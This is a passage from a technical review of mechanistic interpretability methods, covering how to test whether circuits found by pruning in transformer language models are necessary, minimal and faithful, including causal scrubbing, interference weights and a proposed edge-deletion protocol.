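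The "mirror" result partly reflects the choice of measure. The intact model gave the word a probability of about 99.9%, or log-odds of 6.9. Removing the three neurons lowered the probability to about 90%, or log-odds of 2.2. The log-odds fell by two thirds, although most of the probability remained. The loss rose from about 0.001 to 0.10, so the model would still pass a threshold of 0.15.

As a control, removing 11 random neurons in the "eat" example left 99.8% of the probability, so the circuit's 11 neurons clearly matter as a group. But the experiment tested neurons rather than edges, and each circuit came from a single prompt, so the results don't show which connections a general behaviour needs.

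In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". They tested whether a circuit was necessary by replacing its activations with averages and measuring how much of the preference for the right verb disappeared. They tested whether it was sufficient by inserting activations from the paired sentence with a singular subject and measuring how far the preference moved towards "is". They then ranked neurons and took the smallest group of top-ranked ones that scored at least 50% on both tests, which reduces the risk of finding only half the circuit.

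The search for a more detailed circuit in Pythia-1B started with 21 candidate neurons and one attention head. Greedy pruning removed three neurons with negligible effect. The remaining circuit scored 78% on necessity and 83% on sufficiency. A weaker second head also carries information about number, which helps explain why ablation did not remove the whole preference.

The researchers state that they can't guarantee the circuit is as small as possible. Their pruning still usefully adds to the group tests, because it directly checks whether individual neurons are needed. A table of the damage from removing each of the 18 neurons left after pruning would make that check easier to assess.

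### Edges that have an effect and edges that help

Deleting a connection can change the model's output without making it worse. Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) demonstrates that a connection's effect and its usefulness therefore need to be measured separately.

The Anthropic researchers trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and expanded it into about 331 million virtual weights. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one interpretable unit on another, such as the effect of an input token on the score of a possible next token. It is usually a product of several matrices rather than a single stored parameter.

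They measured two properties of these weights:

- Effectiveness is the estimated change in the model's output probabilities when the weight is absent, measured by KL divergence.
- Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is absent. If the loss falls instead, the weight is harmful.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model should predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The researchers call it an interference weight and attribute it to many connections sharing a residual stream with only 256 channels.

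The "utions" weight has little influence in practice because contributions from other parts of the model outweigh it. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token. More generally, the size of a virtual weight poorly predicted whether it helped.

To see how common such weights are, the researchers sampled 1,111 weights and measured their helpfulness over a billion tokens. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each family the best was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights included both helpful and harmful ones. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats.

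These results matter for any search that keeps edges according to how much they change the output. For instance, ACDC with KL divergence keeps an edge that pushes towards the wrong answer if removing it changes the probabilities enough. That is appropriate when the goal is to reproduce the model, including its mistakes. But the edge isn't necessary for the task, and a list of necessary edges should include only those whose deletion raises the task loss.

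It is unclear how many harmful edges a weight-sparse transformer contains. Anthropic's explanation suggests fewer, because training adjusts each edge directly instead of producing it as a by-product of several matrices. But the rule for keeping weights uses only their magnitude, so harmful edges could survive. Recording whether each deletion raises or lowers the loss would settle the question for any particular circuit.

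**Deleting single weights on general text.** *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports the closest existing experiment on the model of Gao and colleagues. It ablates single MLP weights, sampled at random, rather than the edges of a known circuit. The original training data are not public, so the paper uses another collection of Python code. The model's loss was 2.34 on this code, compared with 3.70 on English stories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia, which suggests that the code is a reasonable substitute.

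Deleting a single weight changed the average loss by anywhere from more than 10⁻³ nats per token to less than 10⁻⁶, where measurement noise dominated. The sparse models had many weights with effects above 10⁻⁴, while the dense models had few or none in the sample. The weight that matters mainly at `import` and `from` had an effect of 4.2 × 10⁻⁴. The published distribution groups weights by the absolute size of the change, so it does not distinguish helpful weights from harmful ones.

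A weight can be important for a particular task even if its average effect is tiny. In the constructed one-head model, deleting the key edge raises the loss on quote prompts by 0.56. If closing quotes of this kind make up one token in 10,000 and the weight does nothing elsewhere, the average loss over all text rises by only 0.000056. A test on general text would rank this edge far below the `import` weight, even though the model depends on it completely to close quotes.

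Testing an edge on general text is still useful because it measures what else would break without the edge, which can reveal roles that a task's prompts don't. The task's prompts are needed to measure whether the edge is necessary for the behaviour.

### Edges that everything needs

An edge can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* shows that this can be hard to rule out. The study examines whether models predict a living or a non-living noun after phrases such as "The bridge was inspected by the". It ranks edges with EAP-IG, then deletes them cumulatively from the intact model, starting with the highest-ranked.

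The 20 highest-ranked edges are necessary as a group in all four models tested, although the circuits that reproduce the behaviour contain 1.7% to 13% of all edges. The researchers found no strong backup circuit, even after deleting the entire original circuit.

A cumulative curve is less informative about individual edges. If removing the first of the 20 edges causes the whole drop in score, the score stays low as the other 19 are removed, whether or not they matter. Deleting each edge alone, and then restoring each one while the other 19 stay off, would help to show which ones matter.

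The leading edges in this study include the connection from the input to the first MLP, which many other computations may also use. Wang and colleagues found that the first MLP was the only one whose removal alone spoiled the indirect-object task. Yao and colleagues excluded the first MLP from their agreement circuit because ablating it at the subject was "globally destructive". Deleting such a connection would probably make a model fail at almost any language task.

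Deleting random sets of edges is an incomplete control for general damage to the model, because most random sets miss the few connections that the model needs for everything it does. A better control is to delete the same edge and measure the loss on unrelated text and on a different task with the same format. If performance also collapses on both, the edge is necessary for the behaviour, but a researcher learns little from it about how the model performs that behaviour.

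### A protocol for a nine-edge circuit

The following procedure would determine which of the nine edges in Gao and colleagues' quote circuit are necessary, and it applies to any circuit of similar size.

1. Before running any deletions, choose the loss threshold, the replacement signal and a set of held-out prompts. Fit any scale or shift of the logits on the whole circuit and keep it fixed. Decide whether the claim concerns the circuit alone or the intact model, and preferably test both.

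2. Estimate the noise. Compute the loss separately for each pair of prompts. If the pair losses have a standard deviation of 0.3 and there are 900 pairs, the standard error of the mean is 0.01. A loss of 0.16 after a deletion is then only one standard error above a threshold of 0.15, and the edge should count as undecided. To establish whether an edge has any effect at all, compare each pair's loss before and after the deletion, since this removes most of the variation in difficulty.

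3. Measure a baseline with random edges. The best candidates are the 32 edges that connect the circuit's main components to the rest of the network but lie outside the circuit. Deleting these one at a time from the intact model gives a fairer comparison than deleting edges from unrelated parts of the network. For group deletions, draw random groups of the same size from the 32.

4. Delete each of the nine edges alone. Record the change in loss with its sign, the change in the logit difference, and the change in loss on unrelated text. An edge is individually necessary if the task loss clearly exceeds the threshold.

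5. Delete each of the 36 pairs. If the model survives either deletion but fails after both, the two edges can substitute for each other at this threshold. Then turn off all nine and restore them singly and in pairs, which can reveal a route that works without the others.

6. Run all 512 subsets with the rest of the model ablated. With the 128 prompts that Gao and colleagues use in one pruning batch, this takes 65,536 short sequences, a small job for a model of this size. Retest the subsets that decide the conclusion on fresh prompts, because some borderline cases among 512 will pass or fail by chance.

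7. Repeat the 512 deletions with the rest of the model intact. A subset whose loss is acceptable here but not in step 6 depends on help from outside the circuit.

Statistical tests are a formal alternative to the random baseline. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues (2024) developed tests of whether a circuit preserves a behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to that circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. Circuits built into a model met these ideals, while circuits discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

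The complete table from step 6 is enough to settle every question about minimality. If the nine-edge circuit is subset-minimal, it is the only one of its 512 subsets that passes. If a smaller subset also passes, the circuit contains edges that the task does not need. In the two-head model, for example, 7 of the 16 subsets pass, the ones that contain both edges of at least one head. The smallest of these are the two complete heads. If adding an edge ever turns a passing subset into a failing one, the circuit isn't monotone, and the results of single deletions don't reliably predict the results of larger ones.

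In larger circuits, even testing every pair of edges takes a lot of compute, since a circuit with 500 edges has 124,750 pairs. If 400 of those edges are individually dispensable, the next step is to delete all 400 together. If the model still works, none of them is necessary, and no pair tests are needed.

If the model fails with all 400 edges deleted, the next step is to restore them one at a time. An edge stays on if the model still fails with it, and is deleted again if restoring it makes the model work. If the circuit is monotone, the edges still off at the end form a minimal failing group, meaning that restoring any one of them repairs the model. This takes 400 runs, compared with 79,800 to test every pair, and it can also find redundancy that involves three or more edges. In the two-head model, going through the edges head by head and testing each key edge before its value edge leaves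 the two value edges off, which identifies the two heads as substitutes.

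## Checking that the model itself computes the answer this way

A circuit is faithful if it reaches the answer in the same way as the intact model. A low task loss can't establish this, because searching for a mask is a kind of training. The search doesn't change the weights, but it selects which ones are active, and the selected weights can perform a computation that the intact model never does.

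### How pruning can build a new computation

Suppose two nodes in a model respond to the gender of a name. After a male name, node A raises the logit of "is" relative to "when" by 2, and node B lowers it by 2. After a female name, both effects reverse. The two nodes always cancel, so gender has no effect on the model's choice between these words. A mask that keeps A and ablates B gives a circuit that picks "is" after male names and "when" after female ones, with a logit difference of 2 and a loss of 0.13. The model doesn't do this task, even though every weight in the circuit comes from the model and the circuit fails if it loses any of A's edges.

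A large network offers a search many such cancellations to break. With 10,000 nodes, there are about 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30.

Research on untrained networks shows how much a mask can achieve by itself. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) applied masking to an untrained translation model, following earlier successes with image classifiers. They gave each weight a random value and never changed it. Training adjusted only an importance score for each weight, and the network kept the half of its weights with the highest scores. They also reused a single random layer throughout the network, with a different mask each time. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations.

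| Model | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| random weights and masks | 29.45 | 17.29 |
| the same, with trained token embeddings | 30.95 | 20.35 |
| the same, at twice the width | 34.14 | 25.24 |
| ordinary trained transformer | 34.66 | 27.51 |

The random layers contained no translation algorithm before the search, so the masks must have created one. But these masks had millions of switches and kept half the weights, so the search had far more freedom than one limited to a few dozen nodes. The experiment shows that masking can create a new computation, but not that it usually does so in small circuits.

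Other extraction tools have a similar problem. A cross-layer transcoder is a trained replacement for a model's MLPs whose units can write directly to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested the method on a toy model with a known circuit. The transcoder could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same outputs. For example, if the model computes B from A and then C from B, the replacement can compute both B and C directly from A. A researcher would then wrongly conclude that changing B has no effect on C.

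### A replication that found unfaithful circuits

In early 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether the pruning method of Gao and colleagues has this problem. The researcher trained new sparse and dense models on simple stories and extracted circuits for three tasks:

- **Pronouns:** choose "he" or "she" after text such as "when Rita went home,".
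- **Indirect objects, simplified:** choose "him" or "her" to match the first name in text such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged".
- **Questions:** end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

The replication mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. At a given loss, their circuits were smaller than the dense model's on the first two tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller. The replication counted nodes, whereas Gao and colleagues counted edges, so it also provides evidence that the sparse models' circuits don't just have fewer connections between the same number of nodes.

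The circuits also looked interpretable. In one indirect-object circuit, value channels detect male and female names, and an attention head attends mostly to the start of the prompt and lowers the score of "him" if the first name is female. But four other results suggest that an interpretable circuit may not describe the model.

In the most striking example, the researcher turned the pronoun task into nonsense by making the right answer "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% on the answer. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but 30 is still few enough that a researcher might take the result for a discovery. Here the mistake is easy to spot because the model doesn't complete sentences this way. But pruning could also find a circuit the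 model doesn't use for a task it does perform, and then the low loss would raise no suspicion.

The circuit can also lack an attention pattern that the model uses. In the original model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pronoun circuit keeps this head but none of its query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining value channels respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. A list of necessary edges based on this circuit would omit every edge that determines where the head attends in the original model.

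Some nodes also change their role after pruning. The replication gives three examples:

| Node | In the circuit | In the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| first-layer node, indirect objects | negative on female names | positive on male names |
| attention output, indirect objects | encodes the first name's gender at the last token | does not depend on the first name there |
| MLP output, questions | separates questions from other sentences | does not separate them at the last token |

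The first example is the least serious, because the node's value is higher for male names than for female names in both the circuit and the intact model. A constant shift could explain the difference. In the other two examples, the node in the intact model lacks the information that the circuit's explanation depends on, so it can't have the same function there.

The fourth result concerns new prompts. For the indirect-object task, the researcher pruned only on prompts whose two names had opposite genders. Two rules fit such prompts equally well: match the first name's gender, or choose the opposite of the second name's gender. The rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. After "when Rita was at the store, Mia urged", the first rule gives "her" and the second gives "him".

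The intact model was right 89% of the time on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender ones, so it can't rely mainly on the second rule. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with different starting masks and data orders, and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule, giving the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts. Ablating edges one at a time inside such a circuit would suggest that the connections from the second name are necessary, but would only show that the wrong rule depends on them.

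The researcher also tried a more direct comparison, ablating each node in the model on its own and measuring how much the task loss rose. The researcher then counted how many of the 20 nodes with the largest increases were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But the missing nodes often had dense activations with no clear meaning, and may only keep the network in its normal range, much as a constant would. The researcher therefore doubted that this was the right measure of faithfulness.

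### Zero ablation and normalisation

The replication used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, but this choice may have made unfaithful circuits more likely. The researcher later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, although it gave circuits of about 100 nodes for the pronoun task.

The other detail is the normalisation before the final logits, which divides the residual stream by its size. Suppose ten nodes each write 1 unit towards the right answer and the stream has size 20, so the normalised signal is 10/20, or 0.5. If pruning leaves only one of these nodes and reduces the stream's size to 2, the normalised signal is 1/2, which is also 0.5, so the circuit appears to need only one node even though the model uses ten.

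To prevent this, the researcher recorded the sizes in the intact model and used them in the pruned one. With the sizes frozen, the signal in the example would fall to 1/20, or 0.05. Freezing the sizes led to much larger circuits at the same loss. On the indirect-object task, it made circuits from a model with 3,072 residual channels better at same-gender prompts, but made those from a model with 1,024 channels worse. The researcher had tuned the pruning settings once for each model and reused them in all 100 runs, so either result could partly reflect lucky or unlucky settings.

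Freezing the normalisation still seems right in principle, because the model's own signals determine its scale. The logit scale that Gao and colleagues fit after pruning can have an amplifying effect similar to that of unfrozen normalisation, so a strict test should freeze the normalisation and omit the fitted scale.

### How much the replication undermines

The replication's author faults the pruning method and says the results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. The author proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Until someone does this, the 16-fold reduction that Gao and colleagues measured applies to circuits that perform the task, which may not be the circuits the model uses.

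The researchers analysed the quote and bracket circuits by hand and also checked them against the intact model. The variable-type circuit has no comparable support, so the criticism applies more to it.

A commenter on the replication objected to the comparison with random networks. The commenter argued that looking at a real screw can still reveal something about its purpose, even though searching enough randomly shaped pieces of metal would eventually turn up a usable screw. The commenter also thought the results on random networks were just the lottery ticket hypothesis, the finding that large networks contain small subnetworks that train well on their own. The replication's author replied that those subnetworks are trained, while the masked random networks are not, and the commenter conceded the point. The screw analogy still partly holds, because a search that can build a false circuit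 may also find a true one, but the sufficiency score doesn't distinguish them.

### Restoring random or adversarial subsets

In another reply, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler components, said their group had seen similar problems when pruning graphs of those components. The researcher suggested that the mask search finds important nodes whose effects cancel when all of them are ablated together, and proposed ablating only some of the discarded parts at a time.

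For a circuit *C*, the sufficiency test checks only that the task loss *L*(*C*) is at most the threshold *t*. The stricter test requires

*L*(*C* ∪ *R*) ≤ *t* for every set *R* of discarded parts.

If the discarded parts are irrelevant, turning any of them on or off makes no difference. In the example with nodes A and B, the circuit contains only A. Restoring B brings the logit difference back to 0 and raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.69. If B is on in half the trials, the average loss is 0.41, so even a test that restores discarded nodes at random detects B's effect.

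Random subsets can miss rare failures. If a circuit fails only when ten particular discarded parts are on and ten others are off, about one random subset in a million will trigger the failure. An adversary, a second search for the subset with the highest loss, can find such cases much faster.

However, an unrestricted adversary is too powerful. Suppose a faithful circuit has a logit difference of 4, and 1,000 irrelevant nodes each add or subtract 0.02 at random on each prompt. If the adversary can choose a different subset of nodes for every prompt, it can restore only the roughly 500 that subtract. This lowers the logit difference by about 10, so the circuit fails because of noise.

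The reply therefore recommends making the adversary choose one subset for a whole batch of prompts, because a node that lowers the logit difference on one prompt will often raise it on another. With a batch of 128 prompts, the worst subset in this example lowers the average logit difference by only about 0.7, and the circuit passes. Testing the chosen subset on new prompts would remove most of the remaining effect.

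According to the reply, partial ablation also makes it unnecessary to freeze the normalisation. In some trials much of the network is left on, so a circuit can't depend on the residual stream being small. But a partly ablated network is also unusual, and a failure doesn't show which omitted part matters. Removing nodes from the failing subset until the circuit works again would help locate that part.

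### Causal scrubbing

Partial ablation tests whether the circuit contains the right parts. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests what each part is supposed to represent. A hypothesis for *Causal scrubbing* consists of a diagram of the proposed algorithm and a list of the model components that carry out each step. The method then swaps in activations from other prompts wherever the hypothesis implies that this should make no difference:

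1. Draw a reference prompt and record its right answer.
2. Start at the output. List the inputs that matter according to the hypothesis, and the feature that each one carries.
3. For each of these inputs, draw a new prompt that has the same value of that feature as the reference prompt. For all the other inputs to the same component, draw one random prompt and use the activations it produces.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the components that produce the important inputs, using each new prompt as the reference, until the process reaches the embeddings.
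5. Compute the output from this mixture of prompts and score it against the answer recorded in step 1.
6. Repeat for many reference prompts and compare the average loss with the intact model's.

In the quote circuit, for instance, the value at an opening double quote could come from any other double-quoted string. The key could come from a string with either kind of mark in the same position, because the key is supposed to show only that a quote is present. Everything outside the circuit could come from random code. If the key also carried information about the quote's type, these swaps would disrupt that information and the loss would rise. Sufficiency tests can't detect this, because they don't change the circuit's own signals.

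### The bracket-balance test

Redwood Research applied the method to a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer. The model classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, and it was right 99.99% of the time on randomly generated strings.

The researchers had already worked out an explanation by hand. A head in the first layer computes, at each position, the share of opening parentheses from there to the end of the string. In a balanced string, this share is one half at the first parenthesis and never more than one half after that. The string `())(` is unbalanced even though it has two parentheses of each kind, because the share at its last position is 1. According to the explanation, two later heads check that the counts are equal, and a third checks the share at every position.

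The score was the percentage of performance recovered, where the intact model scores 100% and the same model with its answers shuffled among the strings scores 0%.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| intact model | 0.0003 | 100% |
| the three heads carry the two checks | 0.52 | 88% |
| the count check also requires the string to start with an opener | 0.30 | 93% |
| the same, with details of how the model computes the count check | 0.53 | 88% |
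| the same, with details of how it computes the position check | 0.68 | 84% |
| the same, with both sets of details | 1.22 | 72% |
| answers shuffled | 4.30 | 0% |

More detailed hypotheses allow more swaps, so mistakes in them do more damage. The results support the broad division of labour and show that the detailed account is incomplete.

The percentages are less impressive than they look, because a model can score high without using its input. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so always giving a 26% probability of balance would produce a loss of 0.57. That counts as 87% of performance recovered, more than the two hypotheses with losses of 0.68 and 1.22. The researchers acknowledged that their final result was worse than a constant guess by this measure. They argued that it was still meaningful because the scrubbed model was overconfident, and adjusting its probabilities would probably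 lower the loss. Its accuracy was 82%, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

The scores have other weaknesses. The first hypothesis omitted the requirement that the string start with an opener, and the omission was not apparent from its score of 88%. In one version of the position check, adding more specific claims raised the score from 77% to 84%, for reasons the researchers considered unjustified. A control for the count check replaced the first-layer head's output with its output on a random string and still recovered 84%. The detailed hypothesis recovered 88%, so the proposed explanation of that part of the model did only four percentage points better than random information.

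One of the researchers later said that thinking they knew how to interpret these numbers had been a substantial mistake, and proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability a few months after publishing *Causal scrubbing*, partly because of its negative results. The method remains useful for comparing two hypotheses about the same model, but a single percentage shouldn't be treated as a measure of how much of the model someone understands.

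A high score doesn't guarantee that a hypothesis is complete either, since the hypothesis can omit a correlation that would have hurt performance. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add whichever details change the score most. This could expose an important mechanism that the hypothesis left out.

### Where the sparse circuits fall short

Gao and colleagues write that their circuits do not fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing, which they divide into two conditions. The first requires that any two values with the same meaning under the explanation be interchangeable. For example, if a neuron's value above some level means "this variable is a string", any value above that level should work equally well. Their experiment that forced each node to take one of two values comes close to testing this, and the circuits passed on only some tasks.

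The second condition is that any node outside the circuit can take any value it has on the training text. Gao and colleagues found this much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They defend mean ablation by arguing that unusual activations should usually harm a circuit.

This is plausible for a mask chosen at random, but a search tries many masks and keeps those in which the unusual activations happen to help, as the nonsense circuit shows. The replication used zero ablation, so it doesn't establish how often this happens with mean ablation. Gao and colleagues accept that full confidence in their circuits will require some form of causal scrubbing.

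### Agreement that ends with the familiar data

A simplified model can closely match the original on ordinary inputs but differ from it on others. Friedman and colleagues showed this in their small transformers trained on nested brackets. They left every component in place and simplified only the second attention layer, which finds the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

One method reduced the queries and keys to their few most important dimensions, and another replaced each with the nearest of a small set of typical values. Both used 1,000 training strings to decide what to keep. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. The original was still almost perfect on new patterns, but the simplified model often disagreed with it there.

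The simplified queries and keys seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lose finer distinctions. Coarse information is often enough to find the right bracket in an easy string. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model did poorly at depths of 11 and 12. The original model handled those depths well, although it was trained only on depths up to 10.

A third method gave all the attention to the highest-scoring bracket. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper strings, because the original sometimes gave the right bracket the highest score but spread too much attention over others. A researcher who studied only the simplified model would therefore expect the original to make fewer errors than it does.

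The same thing happened in larger models trained on Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the original less well on other programming languages, especially when the next character completed a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head that copies such words reduced agreement on these characters to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in other languages.

These experiments simplified individual heads rather than extracting circuits, but a circuit could also match the model on familiar prompts and differ from it on new ones.

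### Information that is present but may not be used

We can also misdescribe a model by assuming that it uses whatever information we find in its activations. A probe is a simple predictor trained to read a quantity, such as nesting depth, from the activations. A successful probe shows that the quantity can be decoded, but it doesn't show that any later component uses it.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, compared what probes can decode with what the model uses, in transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. Their probes partly recovered depth and the distance between brackets in the nesting structure, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth. The second attention layer put at least 98% of its attention on the latest unmatched opener. The researchers then removed each signal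 and measured accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions from their openers.

| Intervention | Drop in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| remove the depth information found by the probe | 0 |
| remove two directions that encode distance | 0 |
| remove two random directions | 20 |
| block attention to a random token | 1.4 |
| block attention to the matching opener | 97 |

The distance results come from a model trained on 20 bracket types and depths up to 10. The other results come from models trained on harder versions of the task.

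The attention result is strong evidence that the model reads the opener's type through this one connection between token positions. The first two results are weaker evidence that the model doesn't use depth or distance. The probes read the output of the final layer. If the researchers also removed the information there, as their description suggests, they did so too late to affect the attention layer. In the ideal construction for Dyck languages, the second attention head uses depth to find the right opener, and after that depth is needed only to decide whether another opener is allowed.

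Another experiment by Sharma and colleagues supports this reading. When they removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys of the second attention layer, the share of attention on the right opener fell by between 0.78 and 0.89. They report no comparison with random directions for this test, so the drop may partly reflect general damage. Still, they conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses the decodable information. Removing information shows only whether the model needs it at that point, not whether it needed that information earlier.

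The study also copied signals from a normal run into a run with a corrupted opener. Copying them after the second attention layer repaired every answer, while copying them before it repaired almost none. The full repair was inevitable because the rest of the computation at that position is then identical to the normal run, so only the result from before the layer helps locate the step.

### The checks in order

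The cheapest checks come first, because failing one can make the later ones pointless.

1. **Run the intact model on the task.** If it performs poorly, the circuit may be a product of the search, like the one for "is" and "when".
2. **Repeat the search on a nonsense version of the task and on a copy of the model with random weights.** If the circuits are about as small and accurate as the real one, size and loss are no evidence that the model contains the circuit.
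3. **Freeze the normalisation and remove any fitted logit scale.** If the loss rises above the threshold, the circuit was relying on amplification, and other parts of the model probably supply much of the signal.
4. **Compare activations and attention patterns in the circuit and the intact model on the same prompts.** If a node's activations follow a different pattern, its description applies only to the pruned network. If an attention pattern is missing, the circuit has probably lost the edges that produce it.
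5. **Compare answers on prompts where rival rules disagree.** If the circuit fails where the model succeeds, or succeeds where the model fails, it follows a different rule or omits something that affects the answer.
6. **Restore random subsets of the discarded parts, then subsets chosen by a restricted adversary.** If the loss rises above the threshold, at least one discarded part matters, and the circuit worked only because the search had switched it off.
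7. **Remove each feature at the point where the explanation has the model read it.** If removal has no effect, the model doesn't need the feature there. It may have used it earlier or have another source for it.
8. **Apply causal scrubbing to the full explanation, and report the loss next to that of a constant guess.** If the loss is much higher than the intact model's, some part of the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Dropping the detailed claims one at a time shows which of them cause the damage.

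## When different runs or criteria yield different circuits

More than one circuit may pass all these checks. If two circuits with different edges perform the same task in the same model, a list of necessary edges based on only one of them may be wrong.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

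One search ran every possible subgraph as a separate network, with all other nodes and edges removed, and found 85 that gave the right answer on every validation input. The next step was to look for logic gates that the neurons in each circuit might be computing. Reading a neuron as a gate meant choosing a threshold, counting activations above it as 1 and the rest as 0, and checking that the result was consistent with the neuron's inputs. The 85 circuits had 45,543 complete interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

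The other search started with two logical formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could represent each formula's intermediate steps. Each test copied a group's activations from a run on one input into a run on another, then checked whether the output matched what the formula gives after the same swap. Both formulas passed perfectly, and between them there were 159 ways to assign their steps to neurons.

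These totals overstate the disagreement. In a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 59 circuits with 114,230 interpretations, and they list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Some of the 24 differ because of the threshold that separates 0 from 1. One neuron counts as NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1) with a threshold of −0.003, and as NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0) with a threshold of 0.321. Its activation evidently has at least three levels, so any description with only two loses information.

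Other interpretations use the same thresholds and differ only in the output gate. If *a* and *b* are the two neurons that feed the output, one interpretation has the output computing "not *a*" and another has it computing "*b* and not *a*":

| Network inputs | *a* | *b* | not *a* | *b* and not *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| exactly one is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
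| none produce this combination | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An experimenter could create the missing combination by copying *a* from a run with one input on and *b* from a run with both on. The output would then be evidence for one gate over the other. The number of circuits is also inflated, because a working circuit with one harmless extra edge counts as a separate circuit.

But better experiments don't remove all the ambiguity. The search that starts from formulas already swaps activations between runs, yet 4 of the 56 formulas still passed in the second network. Méloux and colleagues also report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments.

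The number of explanations also grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit a formula rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, for up to four gates. This suggests spare capacity creates many of the alternatives. Weight-sparse training also limits spare connections, so it might have a similar effect, but Méloux and colleagues did not test it.

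### What accurate bracket-matching models have in common

Separately trained models can also solve the same task in different ways. Wen and colleagues worked out how much these solutions can vary when the task is to continue nested brackets. For two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket, they proved what the second attention layer must do for the model to make the best possible predictions on strings of any length.

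A completed pair such as `[]` doesn't affect which bracket has to close next, so the contributions of its opener and closer to the attention layer's output must cancel. Each contribution is an attention weight times a value vector, so if the opener gets a weight of 0.2 and the closer gets 0.1, the closer's value vector has to be −2 times the opener's. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition.

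The proof works by adding more and more matched pairs to a string. Let *s* be the combined contribution of one pair, and *v* the contribution of everything else, including the bracket that still has to be closed. With β copies of the pair, the layer's output before normalisation is

*v* + β*s*.

Normalisation rescales this vector to length one. If *s* is not zero, the result approaches *s*/‖*s*‖ as β grows, so the information in *v* disappears and the model can no longer determine which bracket to close. A model that is correct at every length must therefore have *s* = 0.

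This condition allows very different attention patterns, because the values can compensate for the weights. Even uniform attention works. In `([]`, for example, the contributions of `[` and `]` cancel, leaving only that of `(`. If several brackets are still open and each combination of type and depth has its own direction, the sum of their contributions encodes all of them, and the MLP can pick out the deepest. The model needs a start token, because without one a string would have the same average as two consecutive copies of it.

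An edge can be necessary in one accurate model but not in another. In the construction by Yao and colleagues, the second head has to find the latest unmatched opener, so it can't work without its queries and keys. In a model with uniform attention, deleting those connections changes nothing, because it sets the attention scores to zero, which also produces uniform attention.

Training produces this variety in practice. Wen and colleagues trained small transformers from 40 random starting points and compared their attention patterns on the same string. The average squared difference between two patterns was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. All the models were at least 97% accurate. When they fixed the first layer to supply only type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24, so constraining the architecture can remove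 most of the variation.

Individual weight matrices can be just as misleading. Wen and colleagues proved that deleting weights from a large enough random transformer can make it approximate any given smaller one. Their proof is flexible enough that two transformers that compute different functions can share any one weight matrix. The contribution of a matrix or an attention pattern depends on the values, MLPs and other layers around it, so inspecting it alone can't establish what the model does.

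The balance condition has a version for models that are only nearly optimal, in which *s* has to be small relative to the rest of the signal and shrinks as strings get longer. This version has limited practical use. For two bracket types, a depth limit of 4 and equal chances of opening and closing, it applies only to strings of more than 32 brackets and requires an error below about 10⁻³⁹. Even so, the more a trained model violated the condition, the worse it generally did on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as those in training. Penalising models for changing their predictions when extra matched pairs came before the string improved their accuracy on long strings.

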